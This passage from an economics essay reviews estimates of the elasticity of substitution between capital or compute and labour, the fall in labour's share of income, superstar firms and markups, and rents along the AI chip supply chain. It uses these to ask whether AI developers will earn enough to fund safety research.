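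Prices depend on how much one more unit is worth, and for machine-made goods that is 10e^(−K), which falls quickly as K grows. With L fixed at one, labour's share of spending is 9% when K is one, 12% when K is two, 52% when K is five and 99% when K is ten. Machine-made goods can thus provide nearly all of people's wellbeing while accounting for almost none of their spending. Human work is a luxury in this example. When K is five, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys none of it, while the very rich spend around five-sixths of their money on it.

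Trammell still expects labour's share to fall, partly because natural resources, beaches and historical artefacts will stay scarce as well as human work. Mining already accounts for 1.2% of American output, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation account for less than 0.6%. If spending shifted to goods of this kind, labour's share would fall, but the income would go to landowners and mining companies rather than to owners of compute.

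Scarcity would help an AI developer with a monopoly on some kind of model, but that advantage tends to last only until someone invents an alternative. Original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth today, largely because other companies kept introducing new drinks.

Goods used in contests, such as cybersecurity, could sustain spending on compute more directly, depending on the contest. In Trammell's central case, doubling the quantity of these goods lowers their price by no more than half, so the share of income spent on them does not fall. That share could keep rising in a war that the larger force almost always wins, but it would fall in a lawsuit where both sides already have all the lawyers they can use.

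The value people place on some goods may also fall very slowly as they get more of them. People might keep paying for extra years of life, and some philanthropists might pay for as many happy artificial minds as they could afford. If the value of each machine-made good falls more slowly than the quantity grows, machines' share of income rises.

Trammell emphasizes invention. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend nearly everything else on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Such inventions raise the 10 in the formula, which is the most that machine-made goods can contribute. Oil's share of output rose even as production grew a thousandfold, because people who had first used it in lamps found new uses for it in cars, jets and plastics.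 Advanced AI could find new uses for itself. Better machine-made entertainment would also compete for people's time, so even someone who likes concerts might stop going.

The Mongolian example supports only part of this case. It shows that people keep finding new things to want, but workers made most of those things and collected much of the income. Machine owners would collect that income only if machines made the new goods with little human help, which is the essay's starting assumption. Trammell also grants that people may go on preferring human athletes and chess players however good the alternatives become.

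### When compute's share falls or rises

Compute's share falls permanently if compute keeps getting cheaper while people remain necessary for some essential work, or while demand for what AI provides is satisfied before demand for human work is. It can also fall permanently if energy, land or another input becomes the lasting bottleneck. In these cases, the first link in the argument about safety funding holds in the long run, but it could fail for a long time first. In the table for σ = 0.3, machines' share rises from 13% to 43% as they go from doing 20% of tasks at half the human cost to doing 95% at a hundredth of it. Their share returns to 13% only when their cost falls to a thousandth of the human cost.

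Compute's share of income can fall temporarily if costs simply drop faster than AI takes on new work. Later automation can then reverse the fall, as long as replacing people in the remaining essential work does not cost too much. In that case, the first link in the argument would hold for some years and then fail. Since developers pay for safety research from the money they have at the time, ten years of low income could matter more to them than compute's share in the very long run.

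Compute's share rises as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough to outweigh falling costs. It approaches 100% if the cost of automating every kind of essential work has an upper limit, compute keeps growing, and energy and other inputs grow with it. In that case, the first link fails even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is as low as 0.3. Evidence that tasks are hard to substitute for one another therefore can't establish the link without evidence on how quickly AI is taking over new tasks.

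## Statistical estimates of the elasticity of substitution

In arguments about AI, people quote elasticities of substitution that range from about zero to above two. Much of the spread arises because the estimates compare different inputs:

- all capital with all labour, across an economy or a sector
- AI hardware with skilled and unskilled workers
- the compute and the staff that AI companies use for research

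The first link in the argument about safety funding concerns compute and human work across the economy. The elasticity between AI hardware and workers comes closest to this, but the data on it are thin and recent. Economists have studied capital and labour for much longer, but mostly with data from before machines could write or reason. The elasticity inside AI companies matters mainly for the third link, because it affects how far cheap compute could replace salaries in safety research.

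### Separating prices from technology

Most estimates start from how the ratio of capital to labour responds to their relative price. With a CES production function, the relationship is

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/r) + (σ − 1) ln(A/B).

K is now capital of any kind, w is the wage and r is the cost of using a unit of capital for a year. As before, A is how much work each unit of capital does, and B is how much each unit of human labor does.

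Nobody observes A and B directly. If σ is below one and workers become more productive, wages rise and firms want more machines per worker, because each worker can use more of them. A researcher who leaves out the last term will attribute all the extra machines to the higher wage and overestimate σ. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that researchers cannot infer the elasticity from the history of output, inputs and their returns alone. As Raval explains, some path of A and B will fit that history for any σ.

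Raval uses data on American manufacturing from 1970 to 2010 to show how much this matters. Assuming that A and B grow at the same rate gives an estimated elasticity of 1.9. The estimate drops to 0.56 if one can grow faster than the other by a constant amount each year, and to 0.69 if that gap can change over time. The 95% confidence interval around 0.56 runs from 0.05 to 1.07, so these data alone can't rule out an elasticity of one.

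Piketty's estimate of 1.3 to 1.6 depends on a similar assumption about technology. Piketty also measures capital at market value, so a rise in house prices counts as more capital even if nobody builds a house. Raval finds that without capital gains, the capital stock no longer follows the fall and later rise in capital's share in any of the four countries Piketty studied. The median of the 44 estimates Raval collected from other work is 0.54.

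### Comparing countries

Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014) estimated an elasticity of 1.25 by comparing countries where the price of capital goods fell at different rates. An elasticity above one implies that labour's share of income should have fallen more where the price fell faster. They used this estimate to explain why labour's share has fallen in much of the world. Other economists attribute that fall partly to rising markups.

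The elasticity determines whether capital's share of income rises or falls when capital gets cheaper relative to labor. If capital earns 35% of income and its price halves relative to wages, its share rises to 39% with an elasticity of 1.25 but falls to 29% with an elasticity of 0.6.

Comparing long trends across countries captures slow adjustments that estimates from year-to-year changes may miss. But the method assumes that capital's productivity grew equally fast everywhere, or at least that differences in its growth were unrelated to capital prices. Raval also points out that most countries import nearly all their capital goods, so equipment prices may have fallen fastest in countries that were opening up to trade. Trade can lower labour's share in other ways, for example by moving labour-intensive production abroad.

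### From factories to the whole sector

*Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2021) compares factories across American cities. Wages differ persistently between cities, so a plant in a high-wage city has more reason to use machines than a similar plant in a low-wage one. But a city's wages might also be high because its factories use unusual technology, so the paper uses wage differences that have other causes, such as a pleasant climate that attracts workers. Using the censuses of manufactures from 1987 to 2007, it estimates the elasticity within plants at roughly 0.3 to 0.5. *The Micro Elasticity of Substitution and Non-Neutral Technology* (Raval, 2018) had found the same range.

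The elasticity is higher for manufacturing as a whole than for a single plant, because customers also switch between plants. If one bakery relies on machines and another does most of its work by hand, a rise in wages increases costs more at the second. Some of its customers move to the first, so the two together use more capital per worker even if neither has changed how it bakes.

In the simplest version of Oberfield and Raval's model, the elasticity for the whole sector is

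σ_sector = (1 − χ)σ_plant + χε.

Here ε is the elasticity of demand for each plant's product, and χ measures how much capital's share of capital and labour costs varies across plants. This measure is zero if all plants have the same share and one if each plant uses either only capital or only labour.

Suppose two bakeries of equal size spend 30% and 50% of these costs on capital, which makes χ about 0.04. If σ_plant is 0.4 and ε is 3, their combined elasticity is 0.51. If their capital shares were 20% and 60%, the combined elasticity would be 0.83.

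For American manufacturing, Oberfield and Raval estimate an overall elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7, about a third of which comes from shifts in production between plants. The elasticity fell slightly between 1972 and 2007. Plants in India differ much more in how they produce, and the same method gives 1.1 there, even with the American values for substitution within plants and for demand. An elasticity measured inside firms can therefore be well below one even when the elasticity for the whole economy is above one.

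Oberfield and Raval also estimated how technology and prices each affected labour's share in American manufacturing. From 1970 to 2010, technology that favoured capital lowered that share by about 20 percentage points. Labour became more expensive relative to capital, which raised labour's share, as an elasticity below one predicts, but by less than technology lowered it. Capital's owners therefore gained a larger share even though capital became relatively cheaper and was a poor substitute for labour.

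### Publication bias

Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 when every study counts equally, but they argue that selective publication inflates it.

Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5. A precise study with a standard error of 0.1 will usually find something near 0.5, which is statistically significant. A noisy study with a standard error of 0.5 has to find about 1 to reach significance. If researchers and journals favour significant results, noisy studies get published mainly when they overestimate the elasticity, so large estimates tend to come with large standard errors. Gechert and colleagues use this pattern to estimate the bias, and correcting for it lowers the average estimate to 0.5.

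They then calculated the elasticity the literature implies if studies follow what they consider best practice. The result is 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. The choices that matter most are their preference for comparisons between industries over comparisons between countries, which counts against Karabarbounis and Neiman's design, and their preference for methods that use the return to capital as well as wages. They acknowledge that other economists may define best practice differently, so 0.3 is less secure than the finding of publication bias.

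In their meta-analysis, Gechert and colleagues find that assumptions about technology make little systematic difference to the estimated elasticity across the literature. In Raval's manufacturing data, however, changing those assumptions moves the estimate from 1.9 to below 0.7. Both analyses still favour an elasticity below one.

If compute behaved like capital in general, the first link would hold, and compute's total income would probably fall too. In the two-input model, more compute raises compute's total income only if its share of all income, s, is greater than 1 − σ. That threshold is 70% when σ is 0.3 and 10% when σ is 0.9.

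### AI hardware and skilled workers

Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) estimate an elasticity for AI itself in *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. They first measure how quickly AI hardware has become cheaper. A new chip may cost more than an old one but do far more work, so they use a regression to separate the effect of a chip's release year on its price from the effects of its speed, memory and power use. By this measure, the price of AI hardware of a given quality fell 97% between 2013 and 2024, or about 27% a year. The equivalent price for information and communication technology fell 77% between 1990 and 2001.

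Their production function combines inputs in stages. Skilled workers, defined as those with a college degree, first combine with ordinary equipment. AI is added to that combination, and the resulting skilled bundle then combines with less skilled workers. Buildings enter separately. Each stage has its own elasticity:

| Inputs | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| Skilled workers and ordinary equipment | 0.24 |
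| AI, and skilled workers with their equipment | 0.89 |
| Less skilled workers, and the whole skilled bundle including AI | 2.7 |

Luduvice and Pinheiro used the generalized method of moments to choose the parameter values that make relationships implied by the model hold as closely as possible in the data. These relationships include labour's share of income, the ratio of skilled to less skilled pay, and the requirement that different kinds of capital earn the same return after tax and depreciation. The data cover 1963 to 2024, but the relationships specific to AI are used only from 2013 onward.

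The 2.7 is the elasticity of substitution between less skilled workers and the combination of skilled workers and AI, not between less skilled workers and AI alone. The model assumes that AI works only alongside skilled workers, so it cannot represent a warehouse robot that replaces a packer on its own.

In the model, when the price of AI hardware halves permanently, the quantity in use eventually rises by 89%. The yearly cost of using each unit halves as well, so AI's total income falls by about 5.5%. Output grows by 1%, which takes AI's share of income from 1.3% to about 1.2%. If the weight on AI in production doubles at an unchanged price, the quantity in use and AI's income both rise by 81%. Both changes together raise AI's income by about 72%. These results fit the growth models in which cheaper machines reduce their own share of income and wider automation raises it, though here the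 price effect is very small compared with the effect of wider automation.

The estimate of 0.89 is only slightly below one, and the method makes it hard to distinguish from one. For numerical reasons, Luduvice and Pinheiro excluded values between about 0.95 and 1.05. When they repeated the estimation on 500 resampled versions of the data, the estimated elasticity was always below one, but the top of the interval was 0.95, the edge of the excluded range. The search also started from values below one each time. In a separate check that included values above one, those values fit the data worse.

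A larger problem is that Luduvice and Pinheiro use a broad measure of AI. Their series for AI chips was too short for the estimation, so they used the stock of computers and peripherals, which includes AI servers but also ordinary office machines. To test whether the starting year mattered, they treated computers as AI from 1995 onwards and again got 0.89. They present this as a sign that the estimate is robust. But computers in 1995 could not do work such as drafting a contract, so the result suggests that 0.89 is the elasticity for computers in general.

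### Research compute and researchers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI systems that do research could keep improving AI without more chips. This would be difficult if research needs compute and thinking in fixed proportions. They assembled 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

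The main specification relates research compute per employee to the wage divided by the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and developers increased compute per employee by a larger proportion. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

The alternative specification measures research compute by how many experiments it can run on models close in size to the largest ones. As the largest models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so its cost can rise even while compute gets cheaper. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that experiments and researchers are needed in fixed proportions.

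A simplified example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls by 90% relative to wages, while the largest training runs and research compute per employee both grow a hundredfold. If we measure the research input in compute, a tenfold fall in relative price accompanies a hundredfold rise in use per employee, so the elasticity is 2. If we instead measure it in experiments, and their size grows in step with the largest training runs, each experiment costs ten times as much relative to wages but developers run as many per employee as before, so the elasticity is zero.

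Which specification is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu don't settle this. They note that the main specification has better data, but also that if it were correct, adding the size of training runs should not have changed its result.

The data on research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed, both results could be distorted. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each company can run, which leaves almost no variation in experiments for estimating the alternative specification. Whitfill and Wu concede that its estimate "could be badly wrong" for this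 reason.

They also had to estimate many of the wages, and their headcounts include sales and operations staff. The main result is also sensitive to how they calculate the price of compute. One alternative calculation lowers the estimated elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1 that separates substitutes from complements.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. They suggest that developers randomly vary the staff and compute given to research teams and measure each team's progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

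Suppose compute becomes 90% cheaper, while pay stays the same, for the safety team from the earlier example that spends $50 million a year on compute and $50 million on salaries. With an elasticity of zero, the same work would cost $55 million a year. With an elasticity of 2.58, the team could replace most of its staff time with compute, and the work would cost about $15 million. If safety research resembles the research in the main specification, developers could therefore lose much of their income and still fund as much safety research as before.

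### Applying older estimates to AI

The evidence for an elasticity below one between capital and labour is fairly strong, but it mostly concerns machines that could not do cognitive work. It is most useful for predicting the effects of cheaper chips when the models running on them stay the same. A law firm whose drafting tool halves in price still needs lawyers to check the drafts, and it will probably not double its use of the tool within a year. Over a few years, an elasticity somewhat below one is a reasonable guess for such a price cut.

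When economists estimate σ, they try to remove the effect of changing technology. With AI, that effect, which includes better models, may account for most of what happens. In Oberfield and Raval's data, it already outweighed the effect of prices. An elasticity estimated from the prices of lathes and office computers can't predict when a model will be able to check its own drafts, or how much work it will then take over.

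del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence on AI and employment, object that capital as a whole combines too many kinds of equipment to be informative about AI. Work they describe by Caunedo and colleagues estimates how easily equipment replaces labour in each occupation separately. This explains why typists declined while other clerical jobs grew, which a single elasticity for all workers cannot do.

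Early evidence on AI points towards substitution in some cognitive work. The review reports that demand on online freelance platforms fell by 20% to 50% for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation. However, studies in Denmark found effects of less than 1% on the wider labour market. Luduvice and Pinheiro cite French research in which firms that adopted AI went on to employ more people, even in occupations that seemed likely to lose jobs. None of these findings is an elasticity, because they show what happened to workers as AI spread and improved and don't isolate the effect of a change in its price. The response of token spending to price is closer to the measure needed for the first link.

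Competition between firms could also raise the elasticity well above estimates from individual workplaces. Suppose half of an industry consists of firms that spend 90% of their capital and labour costs on AI and other capital, and the other half of traditional firms that spend 10%. With the values from the bakery example (0.4 within firms and 3 for demand), the industry's elasticity would be about 2.1. A fall in the price of compute would then raise compute's share of the industry's income, even if no single firm found it easy to replace people. American factories have never differed that much from one another, but accounting firms or software companies might if new ones started with hardly any staff.

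The table lists the main estimates. None of them directly measures the elasticity between human work and AI that can do cognitive work.

| Estimate | Inputs | Period | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval, within plants | Capital and labour, US manufacturing | 1987–2007 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Oberfield and Raval, whole sector | Capital and labour, US manufacturing | 1972–2007 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Karabarbounis and Neiman | Capital and labour, across countries | 1975–2012 | 1.25 |
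| Gechert and colleagues | Capital and labour, 121 studies | About 50 years of research | 0.9 uncorrected; 0.5 corrected for publication bias; 0.3 with preferred methods |
| Luduvice and Pinheiro | AI (measured by computers), and skilled workers with their equipment | 1963–2024, AI from 2013 | 0.89 |
| Whitfill and Wu, main specification | Research compute and staff at four AI developers | 2014–2024 | 2.58 |
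| Whitfill and Wu, alternative specification | Large experiments and staff at the same developers | 2014–2024 | −0.10 |

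## Superstar firms and the fall in labour's share of income

American workers' share of income in businesses outside farming peaked at 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Equipment, especially computers, became far cheaper over the same period. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below one, as most estimates suggest, cheaper equipment should have raised labour's share.

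Karabarbounis and Neiman avoid this puzzle by estimating an elasticity above one, and Oberfield and Raval avoid it by finding that new technology favoured capital. Other economists argue that much of the income workers lost went to firms that could charge more than their costs, rather than to paying for capital. An AI developer might also be able to charge more than its costs, even if the chips it uses earned a shrinking share of income.

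### Wages, capital costs and pure profit

Income statistics often count all income that workers don't receive as capital's share. *Declining Labor and Capital Shares* (Barkai 2020) divides this remainder into capital costs and pure profit. Capital costs are what a firm would pay to lease all its buildings, equipment and software for a year. Pure profit, or economic rent, is what remains of the firm's revenue after subtracting materials, wages, capital costs and taxes on production.

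Most firms own their capital rather than rent it, so Barkai estimates what it costs them to use it from the cost of finance, depreciation, taxes and the expected change in each asset's price. In one example, a firm has offices worth $880,000 and laptops worth $70,000. A year's use costs 5% of the offices' value and 41% of the laptops' value, or $72,700 in total. The firm's value added, meaning its sales minus what it buys from other firms, is $500,000, and it pays $360,000 in wages. That leaves a pure profit of $67,300.

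Now suppose the firm raises its prices, loses no customers, and so increases its value added by 10%.

| | Before | After the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Wages | $360,000 (72.0%) | $360,000 (65.5%) |
| Capital costs | $72,700 (14.5%) | $72,700 (13.2%) |
| Pure profit | $67,300 (13.5%) | $117,300 (21.3%) |

Labour's share falls by 6.5 percentage points and the share that pays for capital falls too, although the firm has not replaced anyone with a machine. Someone who counted all non-wage income as capital's would think capital's share had risen from 28% to 34.5%, and might conclude that machines were easy to substitute for people.

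### The rise in pure profit since 1984

Barkai made the same calculation for American corporations outside finance from 1984 to 2014. Their average cost of finance fell from 11.3% to 6.3%. They used more capital in response, but not enough to offset the lower cost, so capital costs fell from 32% to 25% of value added, as an elasticity below one predicts. Labour's share should then have risen, but it fell too, as pure profit rose from −5.6% of value added to 7.9%. The increase in profit was worth about $1.2 trillion in 2014, or $14,600 per employee.

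The rise in the profit share looks more dramatic when it is measured from the early 1980s. Barkai and Benzell (2018), in *70 Years of US Corporate Profits*, find that the share fell from 1946 until then, and that even after the later increase it remained below its level just after the Second World War.

The result also depends on the extra return shareholders require for bearing risk, which nobody can observe. Barkai assumes this premium is always five percentage points over the yield on ten-year government bonds. If it rose above that, some of the measured profit was really a cost of capital. Most of the studies Barkai cites find that the premium stayed constant or fell, which would make the true rise in profit at least as large as the estimate.

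Barkai's data exclude housing, so it cannot explain this result, though it matters a great deal in the dispute over Piketty's figures. Intangible capital is a more serious problem. Official statistics include software and research spending but miss other investments, such as some of what firms spend on building their brands and organisations. Part of the apparent profit could be a normal return on those missing investments. Barkai tried many assumptions about the missing capital, and none explained the whole increase in profit. Those that explained most of it required the missing capital to be worth much more than all the buildings, equipment and intellectual property in the official figures.

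The same difficulty arises with AI, because a trained model is intangible capital. A developer that charges far more than the cost of running its model may only be recovering what it spent on training.

### Sales moving to firms with low labour shares

The rise in profit could have come from most firms or from only a few. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, argue that a few very productive firms took over more of each industry's sales, and that these firms pay out a small part of their income in wages. In their model, a firm's labour share is

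S = α/m,

where m is its markup, the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit, and α is the share labour would receive if the two were equal.

Suppose two firms both have an α of 0.7, but one has a markup of 1.1 and the other 1.4. Their labour shares are 64% and 50%. If each produces half of the industry's value added, the industry's labour share is 57%. If the second firm grows to 80% of the industry, the industry's labour share falls to 53%, even though neither firm has changed its markup or how it produces.

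Autor and colleagues tested this with the US Economic Census, which covers all business establishments in selected industries every five years. Their data run from 1982 to 2012 and span six sectors with about 80% of employment. In manufacturing, where the data are best, they split the fall in labour's share of value added into four parts, in percentage points:

| Source of the change | Payroll only | Payroll and benefits |
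|---|---|---|
| Average surviving firm | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| Shifts among surviving firms | −13.2 | −18.7 |
| Firms that closed | −5.1 | −5.5 |
| New firms | +5.2 | +5.9 |
| Total | −16.1 | −18.5 |

The average in the first row gives every firm equal weight, regardless of size. If one giant firm cut its labour share while hundreds of small firms did not, the average would barely move, and most of the effect would appear in the second row. That row therefore includes some changes inside large firms as well as sales moving to them. In both cases, large firms with low labour shares account for the decline.

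The evidence is weaker in the other five sectors, where the census does not record value added at each firm. Autor and colleagues used payroll as a share of sales instead. In all five, this ratio rose at the average surviving firm, while shifts in sales among surviving firms lowered the sector's overall ratio. The changes in the overall ratio were small, ranging from a fall of 1.8 percentage points in utilities and transportation to a rise of 3.3 points in finance.

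Labour's share also fell more in industries where sales became more concentrated. In manufacturing, a ten-point increase in the sales share of an industry's four largest firms was associated with a fall of about 1.5 points in labour's share. But the four largest firms' share of sales rose by only about one point every five years on average, so this relationship would account for less than one point of the 16-point fall. By contrast, Barkai, using other industry data, calculates that rising concentration could explain most of the decline in labour's share.

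Autor and colleagues find that the link is almost twice as strong in high-tech industries. They name Google and Facebook as superstar firms with few workers relative to their market value.

### Markups and what they leave out

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimated markups from the accounts of publicly traded American firms. They find that the average markup rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016, while the median did not change. The average rose because firms that already had high markups raised them further and because sales shifted towards high-markup firms.

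Company accounts do not show the cost of producing one more unit. De Loecker and colleagues infer the markup from an input that firms can adjust quickly:

markup = (% rise in output from 1% more of the input) / (the input's share of revenue).

If 1% more of an input raises output by 0.85%, and the firm spends 70% of its revenue on that input, the markup is 0.85/0.70, or about 1.21. If the spending falls to 53% of revenue, the markup rises to about 1.60. But the firm may also have changed how it produces so that output depends less on this input, in which case 0.85 is too high and so is 1.60. Economists have to estimate the 0.85 statistically, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the markup.

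A high markup may also only cover fixed costs. A developer with $10 billion in sales might spend $4 billion on running its models for customers and $7 billion on research and training. Its markup would be 2.5, but it would lose $1 billion. De Loecker and colleagues find that overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total costs. They therefore calculated profit after all costs, including overhead and capital, and found that it rose from about 1% of sales to 8%. Profit after all costs is a better guide than the markup to whether a company has money to spare for safety work.

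### Efficiency or weak competition

Autor and colleagues think concentration mostly reflects efficiency. When buyers can compare prices more easily, they move to the most productive firms. Tougher competition also forces each firm to lower its markup, which raises labour's share within the firm. Labour's share across the whole industry falls only if enough sales move to the firms with the highest markups to outweigh this. In their model, that happens only if the best firms are further ahead of the rest than economists usually assume. Under the usual assumption, the two effects cancel exactly.

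In support, they point out that productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. They also find similar trends in Europe, where competition authorities have been tougher on large firms. Barkai instead attributes the falling shares of labour and capital to weaker competition. The size of pure profit cannot settle the disagreement, because an efficient firm with no close rival also earns it. De Loecker and colleagues take no position on the cause in this paper, though they cite related work in which they identify both new technology and changes in market structure as causes.

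How long a firm can rely on its profits depends on how it earns them. A more efficient firm keeps its profits until a rival catches up, while one that profits by keeping rivals out may lose them to an antitrust case. Autor and colleagues also note that one dominant firm can quickly replace another in a concentrated industry. AI development could therefore be very profitable every year without any one developer being able to count on the money for a ten-year safety programme.

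### Labour's share in 2026

The official series that Phillips charts, which starts in 1947, has since reached a new low. Labour's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The series leaves out owner-occupied housing and assumes that self-employed people earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

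A broader measure is employees' pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* reports that this share fell from 58% in 1980 to 51.4% in the third quarter of 2025, while corporate profits rose from 7.2% to 11.7%. These profits include the normal return on shareholders' money, so they are larger than pure profit. By the third quarter of 2026, employees' share had fallen to 49.6%, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). That puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 in which employees received less than half of domestic income.

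Tariffs, rather than AI, explain part of the latest falls in labour's share. Customs duties count as part of the value of output, although neither workers nor owners receive them. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist at S&P Global, excludes such taxes from output in *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (Haver Analytics, 2026). On this measure, labour's share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022 but did not fall between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and early 2026. Prakken expects AI agents to lower it eventually, because they are close substitutes for some workers.

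Prakken's figures stop before the sharp drop in labour's share in the second quarter of 2026. In that quarter, the price of business output rose at an annual rate of 7.0%, while labour costs per unit of output rose at only 1.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Labour's share is labour cost per unit divided by price, so it fell because prices rose faster than labour costs. Some of the drop may reverse if wages catch up with prices.

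Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the gains behind record profit margins mostly to older automation, cost-cutting and non-AI investment. In Roytburg's *'I don't think there's a floor'* (2026), Daco argues that AI has so far mainly concentrated income in fewer firms. In the 1990s, too, a handful of technology companies gained first, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Daco sees no guarantee that AI will follow the same timetable.

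### Rents when the elasticity is low

An elasticity below one limits what compute can earn when its suppliers compete on price. It does not limit rent in the same way. Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on compute that suppliers sell at cost. As in the earlier two-input example, compute starts with 5% of income and σ is 0.5. The cost of compute then falls by 90%. The result depends on how much of that saving sellers pass on:

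| New price | Customers' spending | Cost of supply | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the new cost | $33 billion | $33 billion | $0 |
| Twice the new cost | $46 billion | $23 billion | $23 billion |
| Three times the new cost | $56 billion | $19 billion | $37 billion |

Compute's share of income falls in every row. But sellers who earned no rent before the cost fell can earn $37 billion in rent afterwards, while charging 70% less than before. Customers with few substitutes for compute buy only a little less when its price is higher, so a low elasticity makes the power to set prices more valuable.

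A developer can't set prices for the whole market if its customers can switch to a rival, so its markup depends on the price elasticity of demand for its own product. In a standard pricing model, a firm facing an elasticity of η charges η/(η − 1) times its marginal cost. A developer that would lose 2% of its sales by raising its price 1% charges twice its marginal cost. One that would lose 10% charges only about 11% above marginal cost. Either markup is possible in an economy where compute and human work are hard to substitute for each other.

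Computers are a partial precedent. Computers' share of income has fallen since the dot-com boom in Jones and Tonetti's data, yet some companies that built their businesses on cheap computing became superstar firms. Many of these companies did not sell computing. Autor and colleagues cite Walmart, which invested heavily in technology to track its supplies and stock on a scale that smaller shops probably couldn't afford. Cheap AI could likewise turn the banks and retailers that use it best into superstar firms, while the companies that train the models earn little.

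AI developers would fit the superstar pattern only if a few of them had models that were better or cheaper to run than their rivals', and customers moved to those few. Their prices would have to exceed the cost of serving customers by enough to pay for research and training. They would also have to keep the difference rather than pass it on to chip makers, cloud companies or their own researchers. If star researchers captured it through higher pay, it would count as labour income in the national accounts, and the developer would have no more to spend on safety. The lead would also have to last, or each new lead would have to pay for itself before a rival overtook it. Whether developers meet these conditions depends largely on the structure of the AI market, and their financial accounts provide some evidence.

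## Which companies in the AI supply chain can charge above cost

When a law firm pays for an AI drafting tool, the money passes through a chain of sellers. The tool's maker pays a developer to use its model, the developer pays a cloud company for chip time, the cloud company buys chips from a designer such as Nvidia, and the designer pays factories to make them. Any seller in this chain can keep some of the money as rent if its customers have no good alternative. Frontier developers do much of the safety work, so safety funding depends on how much of the rent they keep.

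### Monopoly pricing under inelastic demand

Suppose one company makes all the memory for AI chips, and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5. If the company raises its price by 10%, it sells about 5% less, so its revenue rises by almost 5% while its costs fall. Further increases keep raising its profit until buyers start to cut back more sharply, so a monopolist that maximises profit would not keep its price where the elasticity is below one.

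Competing sellers keep expanding as long as the price covers their costs, which pushes the price down toward cost. When one of many memory makers expands, for example, its rivals bear most of the loss from the lower price, so it still gains by expanding.

Augustin Cournot, a French economist, modelled the cases in between in 1838 by imagining a few sellers who each choose how much to produce. With n equal sellers and a market elasticity of η, the price is

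price = marginal cost × nη / (nη − 1).

If the elasticity of demand, η, is 0.5, ten sellers charge 1.25 times marginal cost, four charge twice marginal cost, and three charge three times. Each seller limits its output without needing to collude, because it knows that extra output would lower the price of everything it sells. The formula has no solution for one or two sellers, who would keep raising the price until demand became more elastic.

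Component makers often face less elastic demand than the companies they supply. If every chip needs a fixed amount of memory, the elasticity of demand for memory is its share of the final product's cost times the elasticity of demand for that product. If memory accounts for a fifth of the cost of AI services, and the elasticity of demand for those services is 2, the elasticity for memory is 0.4. Lower AI prices would then increase total spending on AI, but memory makers would still have a reason to expand slowly, because lower memory prices would reduce their combined revenue.

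### Factories and memory makers

An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has about 90% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced logic, according to the research group Epoch AI. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory, and TSMC joins it to the logic in a step called packaging. High fixed costs, long development times and the need for skills that companies acquire only through production keep others out, according to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

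The scarcest component has changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory ran short instead. Advanced logic was easier to get because AI chip designers could outbid phone and computer makers for it. In 2025 the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's packaging and high-bandwidth memory but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

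Memory makers have profited greatly from the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion won, a margin of 80% (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Part of that is a normal return on very expensive factories, and the figures include memory for ordinary servers, but a margin this high must include a lot of rent. The company expects the shortage to last through 2030.

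### Chip designers

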